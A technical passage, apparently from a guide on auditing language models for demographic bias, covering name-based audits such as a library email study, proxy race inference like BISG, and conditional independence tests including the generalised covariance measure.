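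For each model, the researchers ran five batches of 500 emails to academic libraries and five to public libraries, which gave 2,500 replies per model and setting. They removed common function words and the titles "Mr.", "Ms.", "Mrs." and "Miss", then represented each reply by the 50 content words most common across all replies from that model and setting. TF-IDF weighting gave more weight to words that were frequent in a reply but appeared in few others.

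Three classifiers predicted the sender's sex and race from these weights. Each was trained on four batches and tested on the fifth, in rotation. The table shows their average accuracy in percentage points above chance, which is 50% for sex and 16.7% for race. Asterisks mark results that were significant after correction for nine tests.

| Model and setting | Sex: logistic regression | Sex: neural network | Sex: XGBoost | Race: logistic regression | Race: neural network | Race: XGBoost |
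|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, academic | 3.64* | 1.92 | 5.76* | 0.53 | −0.51 | 0.89 |
| Ministral, academic | 1.32 | −0.40 | 0.88 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.47 |
| Gemma, academic | −1.12 | −0.12 | 0.92 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.61 |
| Llama, public | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.49 | −1.43 |
| Ministral, public | −1.64 | −0.76 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.37 | 3.09 |
| Gemma, public | −0.28 | −0.92 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

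None of the 18 tests for race was significant, and Wang, Clark and Peña conclude that there is no compelling evidence of differences by race. However, the race result for Ministral in public libraries is worth re-examining. With 2,500 predictions, the standard error of accuracy under independence is about 0.75 percentage points for race and 1 point for sex. XGBoost's accuracy for race was 3.09 points above chance, or about 4.1 standard errors. Logistic regression's accuracy for sex in Llama was 3.64 points above chance, which counted as significant although it is only about 3.6 standard errors.

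The discrepancy comes from the significance test, a t-test on only five accuracies, one per batch. The corrected threshold is a t value of about 5.4, so a margin for race would typically have to reach 4 points to be significant. Under the binomial calculation, a margin of 3.09 points would stay significant even after correction for all 36 tests. That calculation is approximate, partly because some emails share names. Shuffling the race labels and retraining XGBoost would be a better check.

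### Tracing the difference to a salutation

Wang, Clark and Peña fitted a logistic regression to all 2,500 academic replies to find which words distinguished Llama's replies to women from its replies to men. They looked for words with a p-value below 0.001 and an odds ratio of at least 2 or at most 0.5. Only "dear" met both conditions. Llama used "Dear" followed by the name in 66.1% of replies to women's names and 48.4% of replies to men's names. In the public setting, no word met both conditions.

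The classifiers' accuracy understates this difference, so auditors should not use accuracy to measure the size of a difference. A rule that guessed "woman" whenever a reply contained that salutation would be right 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for XGBoost. Because Llama's weights are open, an auditor could also calculate the probability that a reply begins with "Dear" for each name without sampling replies.

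The audit could have missed many differences. A list of 50 frequent words is unlikely to include the titles of recommended books or the names of databases. It also does not capture word order and reveals little about whether an answer is correct. Earlier audits of human librarians assessed quality more directly. Wang, Clark and Peña cite a 2006 study in which librarians gave less complete and less courteous replies to queries signed with African American or Arab-sounding names. Finding no difference in common words does not show that the models did better than those librarians.

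The tests also pool the 12 groups by sex or by race, so if a model treated only Black women differently, both comparisons would dilute the effect. Race was also signalled mainly by surname, and many surnames are common in several groups.

### Finding differences with a language model

Lists of words are hard to interpret when a difference involves tone or content. Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to describe such differences in plain language. They showed it seven prompts at a time, each with one reply for each group, and asked for differences that occurred more than once. GPT-4o then merged similar suggestions into single features and judged which reply in each pair showed each feature more strongly. The researchers kept the features that differed significantly between groups after correcting for the number tested.

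For GPT-4o mini, replies to women's names used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, with ties counted as half. In stories, replies to women's names were more likely to use female pronouns for the main character, at 52.7% of pairs. Differences this small can be statistically significant because the analysis covered 100,000 prompts overall and up to 20,000 for each task. Human raters often disagreed with GPT-4o about which language was simpler (the correlation was only 0.48). The researchers treat these findings as a proof of concept.

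As with a trained classifier, the auditor should use one set of prompts to find features and another to test them.

The study also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred replies. Across four models and 19 sets of prompts, harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before that stage as after it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but an auditor can still trace a difference to a stage of training by running the same prompts before and after it.

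### Masking names and pronouns

A test may reject independence only because replies repeat the user's name, so Eloundou and colleagues replaced the name in each reply with a marker. Without this step, their grader consistently rated replies containing a name as stereotypes that matched the name's usual sex.

Masking only the user's own name with a marker can create a difference between the two lists of names that the original replies did not have. Suppose a chatbot calls the main character Lily in 10% of its stories, whoever the user is. If the auditor masks "Lily" only for users called Lily, their stories will contain the marker where everyone else's contain "Lily". To avoid this, the auditor can mask every name from both lists in every reply. The masked text is then a function of the reply alone, so by the rule for functions it cannot depend on the list unless the original replies do.

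Masking changes the hypothesis from X ⊥ A to g(X) ⊥ A, where g is the masking rule. If an auditor replaced the names in Llama's replies with a marker, the word "Dear" would still reveal a difference. Deleting the whole salutation would limit the test to the rest of the reply. Wang, Clark and Peña left names in but removed titles, so their test would have missed a chatbot that called men "Mr." and women by their first names.

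Whether a pronoun is trivial depends on the task. In a reference letter for the user, the pronoun may follow from the name. In an invented story, the model chooses the main character's sex. Replacing "he" and "she" with "they" would hide that choice but leave other signs of sex, such as the character's name.

The auditor can test the original replies first, then retest them after masking names, salutations and pronouns in turn. If the auditor fixes this order in advance and stops at the first non-significant result, each test can use the 0.05 level without raising the overall false alarm rate above 5%.

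Refusals need separate treatment because they can hide a rare effect. Eloundou and colleagues found that their grader often reported a harmful stereotype when the chatbot refused one name but not the other, even when refusal rates were equal. Suppose this happens in 2% of pairs, equally often in each direction. An auditor would then need about 157,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a net stereotype rate of 0.1%. The researchers removed refusals from the main analysis and compared refusal rates separately.

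### Comparing the cue with harmless changes

Even after masking, a difference may arise because the model is sensitive to any small edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of a cue with the effects of edits that preserve the prompt's meaning. For a medical prompt, an auditor could compare the effect of changing the patient's sex with that of rewording the symptoms. An audit with many names per list already has a similar baseline, because replacing one woman's name with another also changes the prompt. The auditor uses it by shuffling names between the lists, keeping all of each name's outputs together.

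Much of the effect of changing a name can be unrelated to the sex or race it signals. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, swapping a name for one of a different sex shifted a search model's output only 1.21 times as much as swapping it for one of the same sex. For race, the ratio was 1.09.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' decisions with and without information about race and gender. Adding the information shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 logits, enough to move a probability from 50% to 98%, and Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.34. These averages ignore the direction of the shift, and they measure the effect of adding the information rather than the difference between groups. A separate regression showed that both models gave systematically more positive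 answers for some groups.

Other audits have found little difference between groups. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between rating and ranking applications affected the results about as much as the demographic cues did. Auditors should therefore test the kind of output the deployed system will produce, since a result for ratings may not hold for rankings.

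## When the protected attribute is inferred from names or other proxies

An audit of real users may have no record of their sex or race. US lenders generally can't collect an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages, but regulators still check those loans for discrimination. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* that it uses a proxy, an observed signal that stands in for the missing attribute. For sex, the usual proxy is the first name. The CFPB's *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes how lenders use Social Security counts of first names to estimate the probability that a borrower is a woman.

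An auditor of chatbot logs can do the same, or can train a classifier to guess the attribute from the text. Either way, the auditor tests X against a label L instead of A, and how this substitution affects the test depends on what causes the errors in L.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The standard method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s who lives in area g, it estimates the probability of belonging to racial group r as

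P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ_q P(q | s) P(g | q),

where the sum runs over all groups q. Census tables provide P(r | s), the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r), the share of group r who live in area g. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are White, and an area is home to 0.03% of all Black residents and 0.01% of all White residents. The probability that a person with that surname in that area is Black is 0.4 × 0.03/(0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01), or 67%.

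The formula assumes that surname and address are independent within each racial group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other.

BISG mislabels 15.1% of Florida voters, according to *STRATA* (2025), but its error rate varies by race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested BISG on equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters from Florida. BISG correctly identified 86.8% of the White voters but only 48.8% of the Black voters.

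### Errors that only reduce power

Suppose the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's true group, so X ⊥ L | A. If X is also independent of A, then

P(X ∈ S and L = l) = Σ_a P(X ∈ S | A = a) P(L = l | A = a) P(A = a)
= P(X ∈ S) × P(L = l).

So X is independent of L, and a valid test of X against L is also a valid test of X against A at the same level. Even a very inaccurate label does not push the false positive rate above that level.

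It does reduce power. Suppose the two groups are equally large and 15% of the labels are wrong in each. The people labelled 1 are then 85% group 1 and 15% group 0, and the reverse holds for those labelled 0. If the true group means are μ₀ and μ₁, the labelled groups differ by

(0.85μ₁ + 0.15μ₀) − (0.15μ₁ + 0.85μ₀) = 0.70(μ₁ − μ₀).

The measured gap shrinks to 70% of its true size. The required sample size scales with the inverse square of the gap, so the auditor needs about twice as many observations (1/0.49). The MMD also shrinks to 70% of its true value, because the labelled distributions are mixtures of P₀ and P₁ in the same proportions.

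The loss is greater when the groups differ in size. If group 1 is 10% of the population and the error rates are still 15%, only 39% of the people labelled 1 belong to group 1. The measured gap is then 37% of the true gap, and the auditor needs nearly four times as many observations as with true labels.

### Errors that cause false alarms

The proof fails if the errors depend on the text, or on something that shapes the text. Suppose 100 women and 100 men each give one speech in parliament, and half of each group speak about health and half about defence. A model summarises the speeches, and X is the topic of the summary. X is independent of sex. The auditor doesn't know the speakers' sex, so a classifier guesses it from the speeches, with these results:

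| Speaker and label | Health | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Women labelled as women | 48 | 32 |
| Women labelled as men | 2 | 18 |
| Men labelled as women | 18 | 2 |
| Men labelled as men | 32 | 48 |

The classifier correctly labels 80% of the women and 80% of the men. But 66% of the speeches labelled as women's are about health, compared with 34% of those labelled as men's. With a sample of this size, a permutation test of X against L would almost always reject independence. More data would make this false alarm even more likely, because X does depend on L.

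Error rates alone are not enough to detect the problem, because a classifier that mislabelled a random 20% of each group would have the same rates and cause no extra false alarms.

BISG's errors can have a similar effect. Dasanaike reports that it tends to misclassify members of minorities as White if they live in wealthier neighbourhoods, and income may well affect what people ask a chatbot and how they write. BISG uses one generic estimate for all surnames missing from the census table. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found that replacing this estimate with a prediction from the name's spelling made the errors much less dependent on income.

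Labelling errors can also exaggerate a real gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone with their neighbourhood's majority group gets rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

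When a chatbot sees the user's name, the name can affect both the reply and the inferred race label. If the chatbot treats rare names differently and the proxy mislabels them more often, its replies can differ between labels even when they don't depend on race.

### Correcting for labelling errors

If the errors depend only on the true group and the auditor knows the error rates, the auditor can estimate the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the shrinkage factor, 0.70 in the earlier example. To check the first condition, the auditor needs some people whose true attribute is known, and can then test whether outputs differ between correctly and incorrectly labeled people within each true group.

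Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities instead of turning them into labels. Each person counts towards both groups, in proportion to their probability of belonging to each. In the lending example, group a's estimated approval rate is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70%, and group b's is 30%, so the estimated gap equals the true gap.

Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each racial group works if the decision is independent of race within each neighbourhood, so it can fail when a lender discriminates between neighbours by race. On about 17 million mortgage applications, with location as the only proxy, weighting understated racial gaps in approval, while labelling applicants with a single race overstated them. A stricter threshold for assigning labels made the overstatement worse and left up to 63% of applicants unlabelled.

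*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) assumes instead that surnames are independent of the outcome given race, location and other recorded characteristics. In a test on North Carolina voters, its method reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The independence assumption is doubtful for a chatbot that sees surnames, because the chatbot may react to the surname itself.

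*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that an auditor usually can't determine the size of a gap from proxies without strong assumptions of this kind. The auditor can still calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data.

### What else a name signals

In the running example, the auditor assigns the names, so labelling errors can't occur. But a difference between the two lists isn't necessarily due to sex or race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute".

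Names also signal social class. When Morla and colleagues asked models about the names in their audit, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred varied with race. The researchers therefore interpret any disparity as a response to everything the name conveys.

First names also signal age. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) reports little overlap between the most popular names for babies born in 2020 and the most common names in the whole population. Surnames can signal national origin. Ali, for example, is common in South Asia, East Africa and the Middle East.

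Name rarity also differs between groups. The ten most common men's names cover 16% of American men, while the ten most common women's names cover just under 8% of American women. If an auditor samples names by frequency, the women's names will tend to be rarer.

Rare names are more likely to be split into several tokens. For example, "Emily" can be one token and "Emilee" two (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*). Nayeem and Rafiei checked 7,469 fairly common first names against the vocabularies of 12 language models. Of the names associated with White people, 47.2% were a single token in at least one model, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. A large gap remained after they adjusted for the names' frequency and length.

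To test whether the number of tokens in a name matters, the researchers compared 200 pairs of names. Both names in a pair were associated with the same race and sex, but one was a single token and the other was two or three. The researchers measured how much probability the models' intermediate layers gave to adjectives such as "excellent" or "worried" in contexts such as hiring and medical assessment. In all eight combinations of race and sex, they found systematic differences between the single-token and multi-token names. Race and sex can't explain these differences, but they may come from how often each name appeared in the training data, which the researchers could not measure, rather than from the number of tokens.

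How names are split into tokens doesn't fully explain why models treat them differently. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested BERT on questions about social situations. Even among single-token names, the model's errors differed so much between Black and White women's names that a simple classifier separated the two groups perfectly. The pattern was weaker in two other models, and all three models are old.

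### Choosing and matching names

Auditors can reduce these problems by using many names per group and matching them across groups. A good starting point is to match on Nayeem and Rafiei's criteria of frequency, length in characters, and strength of association with the group. An auditor comparing races should also match the number of tokens, using the audited model's tokeniser if it is available. The Census Bureau's 2020 data list popular first names by race and by sex, which makes candidates easier to find.

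A list of names matched by token count may be unrepresentative, because relatively few names associated with Black people are single tokens. If a hiring model penalises names with several tokens, it will harm Black applicants more often, even if it ignores race. An and Rudinger similarly argue that attributing the unfairness to tokenisation would not resolve it. Auditors can use names sampled by frequency to measure how a group fares overall, and matched names to investigate why.

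The rest of the prompt can also reveal the attribute. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study in which nine open models could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés after identifying details had been removed. If an auditor puts a new name on a real résumé, the name and the prose may therefore signal different groups.

### Surnames in the library audit

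The library audit's finding of no significant racial difference depends on how well its names signalled race. Wang, Clark and Peña drew first names by sex alone, in proportion to Social Security counts. They then drew a surname in proportion to its frequency in the 2010 census and a race at random from the racial distribution of people with that surname, repeating this step until they got the race they needed.

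This gives each group a realistic mix of surnames, some of them shared with other groups. Of people named Smith, the most common surname, 70.9% are White and 23.1% are Black, according to NameCensus' *What are the 5,000 Most Common Last Names in the U.S.?*, which reproduces census data. An email from a Smith could therefore count as White in one trial and Black in another. Even an email from a Wang could count as White, since 2.6% of people with that surname are White.

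Some groups have much more distinctive surnames than others. More than 98% of people named Xiong are Asian and more than 96% of those named Barajas are Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), but the audit also included American Indian and multiracial groups, which probably have few distinctive surnames. The audit's first names added no information about race, although real people's first names often do. When Dasanaike asked GPT-4o to classify Florida voters into four racial groups, it was 78.2% accurate with full names and 64.7% accurate with surnames alone.

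The test's level is unaffected, because the assigned race can affect the reply only through the name. But its power may be very low. Suppose only a third of the names in each group signal the group, and the rest are equally common in every group. The differences between average replies would then be a third as large as with clear signals, and the auditor would need about nine times as many replies for the same power. No classifier can predict the assigned race from the replies better than an ideal classifier could from the names.

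The result is therefore evidence about emails signed with these names, and much weaker evidence that the models would treat users the same if they knew the users' race. The finding for sex is easier to interpret because most first names belong to one sex at least 95% of the time. An earlier audit, *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025), also drew surnames from the 2010 census table, so its results for race need similar caution.

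### Stating the attribute outright

An auditor can avoid weak cues by stating the attribute in the prompt. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues compared this approach with several others in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They added a line such as "User is a Black male" to requests for medical, salary or legal advice, then asked the models whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race.

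Llama-3.1 8B, one of the models in the library audit, recognised Black users 99.4% of the time when the prompt stated their race. When the prompt instead gave a first name strongly associated with Black people, it did so only 4.7% to 11.2% of the time, depending on the list of names used. GPT-5.2 recognised them 99.3% of the time from stated race and 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names. These low rates don't contradict Morla and colleagues' result, because the two studies used different names, models and questions. A model may also be able to guess a race from a name when it has to choose one, but answer "unknown" when that is an option.

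Stating race, the stronger cue, also produced larger differences. The shifts in the models' answers for Black and White users were nearly identical when names signalled race, but the correlation between them was about 0.89 when race was stated. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the race the model inferred was associated with a $1,239 difference, while the race the prompt signalled had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the inferred race.

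Stating the attribute directly avoids most of the other signals that a name carries, such as rarity. But few users state their protected attributes, and a model may respond more cautiously when race is explicit. Wang, Clark and Peña cite research in which models, including GPT-4, expressed positive views of African Americans when the prompt named their race, but showed negative stereotypes about speakers of African American English.

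The choice of cue can reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated race in nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least two cues gave significant racial differences in opposite directions. An audit using a single cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for sex. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each separately.

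They also recommend checking how strongly each cue signals the group to the model. But a low recognition rate doesn't prove that a cue has no effect. OLMo-2, one of the models they tested, never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's.

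## Testing dependence after adjusting for legitimate differences

When users write their own requests, different groups may ask about different things. The auditor then has to test X ⊥ A | Z, where Z records the differences that may legitimately affect the output.

### When adjustment helps and when it hides discrimination

Suppose a model summarises 100 speeches by women and 100 by men, and X records whether the summary uses emotional language.

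| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Health speeches | 80 | 20 |
| Health speeches with emotional summaries | 48 | 12 |
| Defence speeches | 20 | 80 |
| Defence speeches with emotional summaries | 4 | 16 |
| Share of all summaries that are emotional | 52% | 28% |

Overall, the share of summaries that are emotional differs by 24 percentage points between the sexes. But within each topic the share is the same for both sexes, at 60% for health and 20% for defence, so X is independent of A given the topic.

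Suppose that 100 women and 100 men, all equally qualified, apply for jobs. A model puts 20 of the women and 80 of the men on a senior track. It then recommends 60% of the senior track and 20% of the junior track for interview, with no gap between women and men within either track. Overall, it recommends 28% of the women and 52% of the men. Adjusting for track removes this whole difference, even though the model's sorting into tracks caused it.

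The two examples have the same counts with the sexes swapped, so no statistical test can tell them apart. The auditor has to judge whether Z is legitimate. It helps not to adjust for anything the system decided, such as the track. Facts that predate the system's decisions can also reflect discrimination, for example if a previous employer promoted fewer women.

### Why no test works for every distribution

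If Z has only a few values, the auditor can shuffle the group labels within each value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test, and it is valid for any statistic.

This approach fails if Z is a continuous quantity, such as years of experience measured to the day, because almost every value occurs only once and there is nothing to shuffle. Grouping the values into bins makes shuffling possible, but Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* that it loses the guarantee. Suppose a model's score equals the applicant's years of experience. Among applicants with 0 to 10 years, women might average 4 and men 6. Their scores would then differ within the bin, even though sex adds no information about the score once experience is known.

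No method removes the problem completely. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that when Z is continuous, any test that rejects with probability at most α under every distribution with X ⊥ A | Z also rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in which X depends on A given Z. At α = 0.05, such a test has no more power than rejecting at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds at every sample size and applies even when A has only two values. By contrast, a permutation test of unconditional independence controls the level under every distribution with X ⊥ A and still has power.

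The proof hides A in the digits of Z. Suppose a test has 30% power against some distribution in which X depends on A given Z. We then alter each value of Z by keeping the first twelve decimal places, setting the thirteenth to 0 or 1 according to the person's group, and filling in the rest at random. Z now determines A, so A adds no information about X once Z is known, and X ⊥ A | Z holds. But no value of Z has moved by more than 10⁻¹², so unless the test is sensitive to such tiny changes, it will still reject about 30% of the time, a false alarm rate far above 5%. The full proof also covers sensitive tests, by considering many ways of hiding A and showing that at least one of them causes too many false alarms.

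Every useful test has to assume that some implausible relationships don't exist, such as a person's sex being encoded in the thirteenth decimal place of a measurement. Less extreme versions of the problem are realistic. For example, a detailed job history may reveal sex in ways that a simple regression misses. If the output responds to the same details, a test can mistake their effect for an effect of sex.

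Some tests assume that the auditor knows each person's probability of belonging to each group given Z. Others assume that X and A vary smoothly with Z, or that a regression can predict them accurately from Z.

### Redrawing the labels

The conditional randomisation test, from *Panning for Gold* (2016), requires the distribution of A given Z. For a two-valued attribute, this is the probability e(z) = P(A = 1 | Z = z).

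1. Choose a statistic T and compute it on the real data.
2. Draw a new label for each person i, which is 1 with probability e(Z_i) and 0 otherwise. Keep X and Z as they are and recompute T.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and compute the p-value as for a permutation test, with redrawn values in place of shuffled ones.

If X ⊥ A | Z, the output gives no information about the group beyond what Z gives, so the real labels are one more draw from the same probabilities as the redrawn labels. The real and redrawn values of T are therefore exchangeable, and the p-value is valid at any sample size.

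If the auditor assigns the labels, for example by signing 70% of nursing requests and 30% of engineering requests with women's names, e(z) is known exactly. With observational data, the auditor has to estimate e(z). The estimate doesn't require any model outputs, so an auditor of parliamentary summaries could use years of archived speeches to estimate it and pay for only a few thousand summaries.

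Errors in the estimate cause false alarms, which become more frequent as the audit grows. Suppose women give 80% of health speeches, but the auditor's estimate is 77%. Among the health speeches with emotional summaries, T is the number given by women. By a normal approximation, a test at the 0.05 level would give a false alarm 16% of the time with 100 such speeches and 74% of the time with 1,000. *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests* (2022) reports that false discoveries often stay under control in practice, even with a simple normal model of the unknown distribution, but this doesn't guarantee the same for another data set.

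Berrett and colleagues' conditional permutation test reorders the real labels instead of drawing new ones. It chooses an ordering π with probability proportional to

Π_i P(A = a_π(i) | Z = z_i),

where a_π(i) is the label that person i receives. Suppose there are two speeches, one by a woman and one by a man, and the probabilities that a woman gave them are 0.8 and 0.2. Giving the woman's label to the first speech has weight 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and giving it to the second has weight 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The test therefore chooses the first arrangement 94% of the time. If everyone had the same probability, this would be an ordinary shuffle.

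Reordering protects against some errors in the estimated distribution. If the estimated odds of being a woman are 20% too high for everybody, the conditional permutation test is unaffected because every ordering has the same number of women, whereas the conditional randomisation test would draw too many women. More generally, Berrett and colleagues proved that the most such errors can inflate the false alarm rate, across all choices of statistic, is no greater for the permutation test than for the randomisation test. In their simulations, the two tests had similar power.

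### A test of equalised odds

Equalised odds is X ⊥ A | Y, so the true outcome Y takes the place of Z. Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, test it by redrawing the labels:

1. Use part of the data to train a second model that predicts the output X from A and Y.
2. On the rest, compute the second model's average squared error with the real labels.
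3. Redraw each label from the distribution of A given Y, recompute the error, and repeat K times.
4. Report p = (1 + the number of redrawn errors no larger than the real one)/(K + 1).

If equalised odds fails, the real labels help predict the output, so the error with the real labels should be smaller than the error with most sets of redrawn labels. Redrawing the labels without regard to Y would test demographic parity instead.

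In these experiments, Y is a single number or one of a few classes, so the distribution of A given Y is much easier to estimate than one that depends on a whole job history. Romano and colleagues estimate the distribution of Y within each group and apply Bayes' rule.

In a simulated example, 90% of the people belonged to one group. An ordinary linear regression had a root mean squared error of 1.79 for the majority and 5.48 for the minority, and the test gave p = 0.001. Romano and colleagues then trained the model with a penalty for violating equalised odds, which gave errors of 3.41 for the majority and 3.31 for the minority, with p = 0.476. Predictions improved for the minority but became much worse for the majority, and the overall error rose from 2.40 to 3.40.

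They also predicted the use of medical services in a survey of 15,656 people, with race as the protected attribute. Models trained without a fairness penalty gave small p-values, while those trained with one gave p-values spread between 0 and 1, as expected if equalised odds holds. The p-values for the penalised models may be too favourable because the researchers tuned each method on the whole data set, partly so that it would pass the test. They acknowledge that the results remain somewhat optimistic.

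### Kernel tests and Condor

Kernel tests rely on relationships with Z being smooth. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) starts from the same tables of pairwise similarities as HSIC, uses regression to remove whatever Z predicts from each table, and applies HSIC to what is left. The regression needs more data to remove jagged relationships than smooth ones, and anything it fails to remove can look like dependence on A. According to Shah and Peters, KCI's guarantee is only pointwise. For any one distribution, the false alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows, but no sample size is large enough for all distributions.

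*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with label redrawing in a method called Condor. Condor is for rankings the auditor cannot query, such as a finished list of job applicants. The auditor needs the ranking X, the protected attributes A and the task-relevant features Z.

1. Make three n × n tables of similarities between people, K_X, K_A and K_Z.
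2. Compute R = I − K_Z(K_Z + nεI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant, 0.001 by default. Replace K_X with RK_XR and K_A with RK_AR, which removes what Z predicts.
3. Convert the remaining similarities to distances and centre both tables, as for distance covariance.
4. Compute the distance correlation, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a model of A given Z, redraw the attributes many times (1,000 in the experiments), and report the share of redrawn scores at least as large as the real one.

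Positions in a ranking are not independent observations, since only one person can be first. Step 5 doesn't require independent positions, because it holds the ranking fixed and redraws only the attributes. However, the p-value can be exactly zero because the formula doesn't count the real arrangement. The scores depend on the data set, so an auditor cannot compare them between data sets.

Ferrara and colleagues pair Condor with an ordinary test of independence and interpret the results as follows.

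| | X independent of A | X dependent on A |
|---|---|---|
| X independent of A given Z | No influence | Indirect influence through Z |
| X dependent on A given Z | "Causally impossible" | Direct influence |

They assume that Z affects the ranking, that the ranking doesn't affect Z, and that nothing else affects A. Even then, the "impossible" case can occur if two effects cancel. Suppose women average two more years of experience than men, with the same spread, and the ranking system deducts two years from every woman's total. Women and men are then distributed equally across the ranking, but each woman ranks below men with the same experience.

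The experiments used artificial rankings and real outcomes. With artificial rankings of people in two public data sets, one on criminal defendants and one on income, Condor increasingly detected the influence of protected attributes as the researchers made it stronger. When they replaced the attribute with random noise, Condor correctly gave high p-values, while KCI and another adjusted form of distance correlation wrongly rejected independence. Condor's advantage over KCI may come mostly from redrawing the labels, because KCI got its p-values from an approximate formula. Running KCI with redrawn labels would show whether it does.

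For the final experiment, Ferrara and colleagues used the outcomes recorded in five data sets as rankings. Most attributes appeared to have no influence because two tests failed to reject the null hypothesis, which could also result from low power. In the income data, race had a direct influence, meaning that it helped to predict income after adjusting for 12 recorded features. Unrecorded features, such as the quality of someone's schooling, could also explain this.

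### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters' generalised covariance measure (GCM) is a test that replaces the assumption about smoothness with one about prediction. It applies when X is a single score, such as how technical a reply is.

1. Fit a regression f̂(z) that predicts X from Z.
2. Fit a regression ĝ(z) that predicts A from Z. If A is 0 or 1, this estimates the probability of belonging to group 1.
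3. For each person, multiply the two prediction errors (residuals): R_i = (x_i − f̂(z_i))(a_i − ĝ(z_i)).
4. Compute T = √n × (mean of the R_i)/(standard deviation of the R_i), and reject at the 0.05 level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If the products for 400 replies have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.25, then T = 20 × 0.03/0.25 = 2.4 and the p-value is about 0.016.

If X ⊥ A | Z and both regressions are perfect, the products average zero and T is approximately standard normal. Imperfect regressions add a bias to the numerator of T,

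b = (1/√n) Σ_i (f(z_i) − f̂(z_i))(g(z_i) − ĝ(z_i)),

where f and g are the true conditional means. The size of b is at most √(n × E_f × E_g), where E_f and E_g are the average squared errors of the two estimated functions. The main requirement is therefore that E_f × E_g shrinks faster than 1/n. It is enough for each to shrink faster than 1/√n, which many regression methods can achieve, and a very accurate regression for A can make up for a poorer one for X.

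In the earlier example, the auditor underestimated women's share of health speeches by three percentage points. Suppose the estimated share of emotional summaries is also off by three points. With 1,000 health speeches, the two errors shift T by about 0.15, which raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 5.2%. The improvement comes from subtracting both predictions, so an auditor who redraws labels could use the same statistic.

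The GCM detects dependence only when the average product differs from zero. Suppose a chatbot's replies to women are one point more technical than its replies to men on health and one point less technical on defence. If the topics are equally common and half the users in each are women, the products average to zero and the test has no power. The GCM also misses some relationships with numerical attributes. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example equivalent to X = A² + noise, where A is standard normal and unrelated to Z. If A were age, measured from the average, the youngest and oldest users would get similar replies that differed from everyone else's, but the covariance between X and A would be zero.

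Testing whether the residuals are independent, using HSIC for example, can cause false alarms. Shah and Peters take three independent standard normal variables, Z, N₁ and N₂, and set X = Z·N₁ and A = Z·N₂. Then X ⊥ A | Z, and the best prediction of both X and A from Z is always zero, so the residuals are X and A themselves. When Z is far from zero, both residuals tend to be large, so they are dependent. A powerful independence test would reject, even with perfect regressions.

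For an embedding, the auditor can compute T for every coordinate and use the largest absolute value as the test statistic. The auditor sets the threshold by simulating normal variables with the same correlations as the products of residuals. This test works best when only a few coordinates depend on the group. It requires a regression for each coordinate, and it can miss differences that cancel across topics.

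### The projected covariance measure

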